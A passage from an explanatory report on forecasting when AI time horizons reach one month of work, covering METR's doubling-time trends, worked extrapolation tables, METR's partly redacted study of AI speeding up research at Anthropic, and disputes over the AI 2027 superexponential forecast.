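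Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates in informal polls in October. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these estimates were accurate, productivity would be doubling every few months, which would be enough for the last row of the table. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

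### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before METR published it on 5 November, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public. The cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, a detailed description of the data and most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR could still say how much access it had and whether a conclusion depended on redacted material.

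Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster. He added that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

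For a compute forecast, the most important omission is the bottleneck analysis. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this, because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Without the analysis, outsiders can't tell how close any of those limits was or how much compute Anthropic expected to need for experiments.

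On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, listed in METR's *Updates*. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, Rodriguez reports. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time the speed-up from AI reached a factor of two, or two years of progress in one. It has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed that threshold.

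## Extrapolating the horizon trend to a date

To turn the horizon trend into a date, a forecaster picks a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the work is in choosing these three numbers and estimating how far off each could be.

### Counting doublings to a one-month task

If a model released on day t₀ has a horizon of h₀, and horizons double every D days, they reach a target H on

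date = t₀ + D × log₂(H / h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come.

Many forecasters use one month of work as the target. Kwa and colleagues, who count a month as 167 working hours, give two reasons for choosing it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most experts who have a month for the same task would also beat people at writing large programs, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a new hire does. The forecast by Kwa and colleagues covers only software and research tasks.

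The newest starting value comes from TH2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week. One of them is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. If a work week is 40 hours, a 167-hour work month is log₂(167/40), or 2.06, doublings away. At the 110-day doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, the horizon would reach a month 227 days after that release, in April 2027.

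"About a work week" is a rounded figure, so it is worth repeating the calculation from Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR published an interval. Its 12 hours in February 2026 leave 3.8 doublings. The table also uses the two ends of its interval, 5 and 66 hours, and doubling times from METR's earlier trends:

| Doubling time | GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, 66 hours |
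|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2027 | May 2027 | June 2026 |
| 110 days | April 2027 | March 2027 | August 2027 | July 2026 |
| 131 days | May 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 | July 2026 |
| 207 days | November 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 | November 2026 |

The two ends of the interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 11 months at the fastest rate and more than two years at the slowest. According to Lee, David Rein of METR called this measurement "extremely noisy". A later measurement can narrow the range. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a week in September 2026, the dates in June and July 2026 were too early, at least for public models.

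The two central estimates at 110 days, March and April 2027, are less independent than they look. Kinniment and colleagues fitted their trend across both task suites, so extrapolating from any model near that line gives about the same date.

### Starting from the newest model or from the line

The newest record is not always the best starting point. A model can set a record partly because the task suite happens to suit it, and a forecast that starts from its horizon then tends to give a date that is too early. A fitted line reduces this error by averaging over several models. The line through six TH1.1 models, for example, has a doubling time of 137 days and reaches 309 minutes at the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Extending it gives a one-month horizon in October 2027. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon at the same growth rate gives July 2027. A forecaster who thinks growth has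 sped up has a reason to start from the newer model, but should then also use a shorter doubling time.

Horizons also become public only after a delay. METR publishes one only once the model is public and it has an estimate it considers reliable, and it skips some releases. In September 2026, its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The extrapolated date is therefore the date on which a company releases a model with a one-month horizon, and the company will probably have had the model for some time by then.

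### When the doubling time matters more than the level

METR illustrates how the doubling time affects the projected date using OpenAI's o1. Its horizon was 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours. At roughly 0.6 years per doubling, eight doublings take 4.8 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be another 4.8 years later, whereas if o1's true horizon were half as long, it would need one more doubling and the date would be only 0.6 years later.

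If the target is n doublings away, doubling the doubling time delays the date n times as much as halving the starting horizon. The doubling time therefore matters less, relative to the starting horizon, as the target gets closer. The target is only about two doublings away from GPT-6 Astra, so an error in the doubling time matters only about twice as much as an error of the same size in the starting horizon.

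For a one-month horizon, however, errors in timing people now affect the date more through the level of the horizons than through their doubling time. When ErnestScribbler varied the human times behind the horizons, doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Over about two doublings of 110 days, a 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date by 23 days, and a factor of 2.3 in the level shifts it by 132 days. The choice of period matters even more, since replacing the doubling time of 110 days with 207 delays the date by 200 days.

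### Combining the uncertainties

The choice of 167 hours as the target is also uncertain. A forecaster usually cares about some ability, such as running a research project without help, and can only guess what horizon that ability requires.

Suppose the 40-hour starting value and the 167-hour target could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time is between 89 and 131 days, and these are 95% ranges with independent errors. A factor of two is one doubling, or 110 days, so the first two errors combine to √(110² + 110²), or 156 days. An error of 21 days in the doubling time adds up to 43 days over 2.06 doublings. The total error is √(156² + 43²), or 162 days, which puts the one-month horizon between November 2026 and September 2027.

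These ranges are assumptions chosen to show the method. For lopsided ranges such as Claude Opus 4.6's, a better method is to draw the three numbers at random many times, calculate a date from each draw and report the middle 95% of the dates. The starting horizon and the doubling time should come from the same bootstrap draw because their errors are linked. If the newest horizons are overestimated, the starting horizon is too high and the doubling time is too short, and both errors make the date too early.

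These calculations assume a constant growth rate. The simplest way to include a change is to split the period in two and give each part its own doubling time. If horizons doubled every 110 days until the end of 2026 and every 207 days after that, perhaps because companies could no longer expand their compute as quickly, the one-month horizon would arrive in July 2027, three months later than with steady growth. The delay is short because the target is close. The same slowdown would delay a target ten doublings away by more than two years.

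### The original paper's forecast

In 2025, with o3 as the newest model, Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon. Their paper gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in its introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in its discussion. The narrower range matches the 80% interval of about two years in the paper's extrapolation section.

Extrapolating from o3's 110-minute time horizon at 207 days per doubling gives December 2028. The central estimate is about half a year later, presumably because o3 was above the fitted line.

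To see what the date depends on, they changed one thing at a time, made 10,000 random variations of it and recorded the date each one implied. The figure that shows the results covers:

- which tasks, attempts and models are in the data
- how the fit weights similar tasks, and how strongly it penalises steep slopes
- random errors in the human times
- a trend fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025

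The 80% interval was fairly narrow because hardly any of these variations made horizons double much more slowly than every eight months. But it reflects only uncertainty about the past trend. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between METR's tasks and real work, to which Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty.

They also reported that a one-month horizon could come as early as the start of 2027 if the 2024 and 2025 trend continued. By November 2026 this looked like the more accurate forecast, since the newest TH2 value points to spring 2027 and the 80% interval begins in mid-2028.

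### How earlier forecasts turned out

We can test old forecasts against horizons that METR measured later. Starting from o3's horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, the long-run doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of 5.4 hours in February 2026. The paper's doubling time for 2024 models, 143 days, predicts 8.4 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

This test slightly overstates the forecasts' accuracy because it uses the figure of 121 minutes, which METR published only in January 2026, when it moved to TH1.1. With o3's 94 minutes on TH1, the two predictions would have been 4.2 and 6.5 hours.

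People who knew the data well also underestimated how fast horizons would grow. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the record was 2 hours 42 minutes, METR staff forecast the longest horizon that would be measured by the end of 2026. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours, and 10 gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Interpolating between these gives a median of about 22 hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of 134 days. The forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting a similar measure, which the staff thought only about 60% likely because the suite had so few long tasks. Cotra's median forecast in January 2026 was 24 hours.

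| Forecast | For | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207-day trend from o3 | February 2026 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 143-day trend from o3 | February 2026 | 8.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 207-day trend from o3 | September 2026 | 11 hours | about 40 hours |
| 143-day trend from o3 | September 2026 | 23 hours | about 40 hours |
| Poll of METR staff | end of 2026 | about 22 hours | about 40 hours by September |
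| Cotra | end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by September |

All six forecasts in the table were too low, but the misses are not independent, because every forecast assumed a doubling time longer than the one that followed and four of the comparisons depend on the same rounded TH2 figure. If TH2 gives longer horizons than TH1.1 would have, those four misses are smaller than they look. The February comparison doesn't involve TH2, but Claude Opus 4.6's interval includes both predictions, one of them barely. Horizons doubled every 115 days from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, and every 117 days from o3 to GPT-6 Astra.

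Predictions of fast growth have also failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in August 2025 at arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs would bring very fast progress that year. Those arguments implied that horizons might reach 8 hours by then, but GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. Extrapolating from GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon with his 135-day doubling time gives about 9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later.

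### From a horizon to automated coding

A one-month horizon is still only a test result, whereas the AI Futures Project wants to know when AI will take over the work of building AI. Its scenario *AI 2027* came with a forecast of when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's methods extends METR's trend. The forecasters give a range for each input, and a program draws from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of dates.

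They start by choosing the horizon at which an AI could do this work. Nobody has observed such an AI, so the choice is a judgement, and a reasonable range runs from months to many years of human work. Then they allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real ones. If horizons on real work are ten times shorter, the AI needs a horizon ten times longer on METR's tasks, which adds 3.3 doublings. Naam thinks the gap is much larger than tenfold, but acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters knew it could be significant.

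The effect of the gap depends on whether growth is exponential or superexponential. Suppose each doubling takes a fraction r less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

where D is the length of the first. With r at 10%, even infinitely many doublings take only 10 × D. The example below starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours and aims for one work year, or 2,000 hours, with a first doubling of 110 days:

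| Gap between METR's tasks and real work | Every doubling takes 110 days | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 100 times | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |

With exponential growth, each factor of ten in the time horizon delays the forecast date by a year. With superexponential growth, the first factor of ten adds about four months and the next adds three. So Naam and the AI Futures Project can agree that a large gap exists but disagree about how much it matters. Naam writes that the original scenario overestimates, by more than a factor of 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. On the superexponential curve, that would be a delay of about seven months.

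Another way to handle the gap is to extrapolate directly from real work. The success rates OpenAI published for its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours in October 2026. A one-month horizon is 6.2 doublings beyond that. At the doubling time of about five months implied by the same data, the horizon would reach one month in the spring of 2029, two years later than on METR's tasks. With a doubling time of 110 days, it would reach one month in September 2028. Both dates depend on a curve drawn through two success rates, so they are much rougher than the ones based on METR's suite.

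The remaining step is to adjust for AI speeding up research. If AI makes research twice as fast, each doubling takes half as long, which lets AI speed up research further. A doubling time measured in 2026 probably already reflects some of the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, so dividing 110 days by 1.9 would count that part twice. Only further increases in the speed-up should shorten the doubling time. If the speed-up went from 1.9 to 3.8, for example, the doubling time would fall from 110 days to 55.

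According to METR's February 2026 progress report, the AI Futures Project later replaced its original method with a more detailed model, and a METR researcher published a simplified version of that model.

### The dispute over the superexponential curve

The most thorough criticism of the original forecast was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a LessWrong post from June 2025. It argues that the superexponential curve has little support in theory or data. Extended backwards, the curve implies past doubling times that do not match METR's. The post also points out that a chart the forecasters shared publicly did not come from the model they used for the forecast.

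Another of its criticisms is that the starting horizon hardly affects the result. The formula above shows why. Cutting the starting horizon in the example by a factor of 1,000, from 4 hours to 14 seconds, delays the target date by only nine months, as long as the first doubling still takes 110 days. With exponential growth, the delay would be three years. The forecast therefore depends far more on the assumed curve than on the starting horizon, its main measurement.

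The AI Futures Project accepted some of these criticisms and corrected its model, but still treated superexponential growth as likely enough to include, for two main reasons. The first is that an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have no finite horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon. The second is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs to learn little to manage a two-year one, whereas moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require learning a lot.

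These are good reasons to expect an upward bend at some point, but they don't show that it has begun or that 10% per doubling is a better guess than 2%. At 2%, the example without a gap takes 2.5 years, which is much closer to the exponential answer of 2.7 years than to the 1.8 years at 10%. The horizon data count against a sharp bend, since METR found that an exponential fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve does. They don't rule out a gentle bend, because milder superexponential curves fitted about as well as an exponential in the Bayesian re-analysis of the TH1.1 results. A forecaster who uses a superexponential curve should also publish the exponential date, so that readers can see how much the bend changes the result.

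### Forecasts from November 2026

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in November 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group now focuses on two milestones, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that could take over all of AI research and a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) that could automate all white-collar work. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median for an SAR from about 2030 to 2027. His colleagues also think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

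The forecasters name METR's study of Anthropic, rather than the horizon trend, as their biggest single source for the change. They calculate that if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Measured by horizons, however, progress is behind the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario's chart had AI completing, by late 2026, software tasks that take people months. The newest public models can complete tasks that take about a week. Reaching even two months would take three more doublings, or 11 months at the current rate. The scenario's curve is also for 80% success, which is harder to reach than 50%.

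So Lifland's three-year change depends mostly on a study whose most important evidence Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the study "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending does, and the forecasters would be wrong to extrapolate the acceleration as if a feedback loop were driving it.

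Thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He also thinks the forecasters are partly making up for updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to TED-AI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI exists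 before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The survey took place before METR's study of Anthropic, but neither six months of news nor a different reading of METR's chart can explain a gap of more than 20 years. If horizons kept doubling every 110 days until 2050, they would double more than 70 times, and long before then a single task would take a person more than a lifetime. The experts must therefore expect the growth to slow sharply, or think that long horizons on software tasks are weak evidence of AI's abilities in most occupations. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But those results can show only that the experts are wrong about benchmarks. An expert who doubts that software skills carry over to other jobs could accept a one-month horizon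 in 2027 and still answer 2050.
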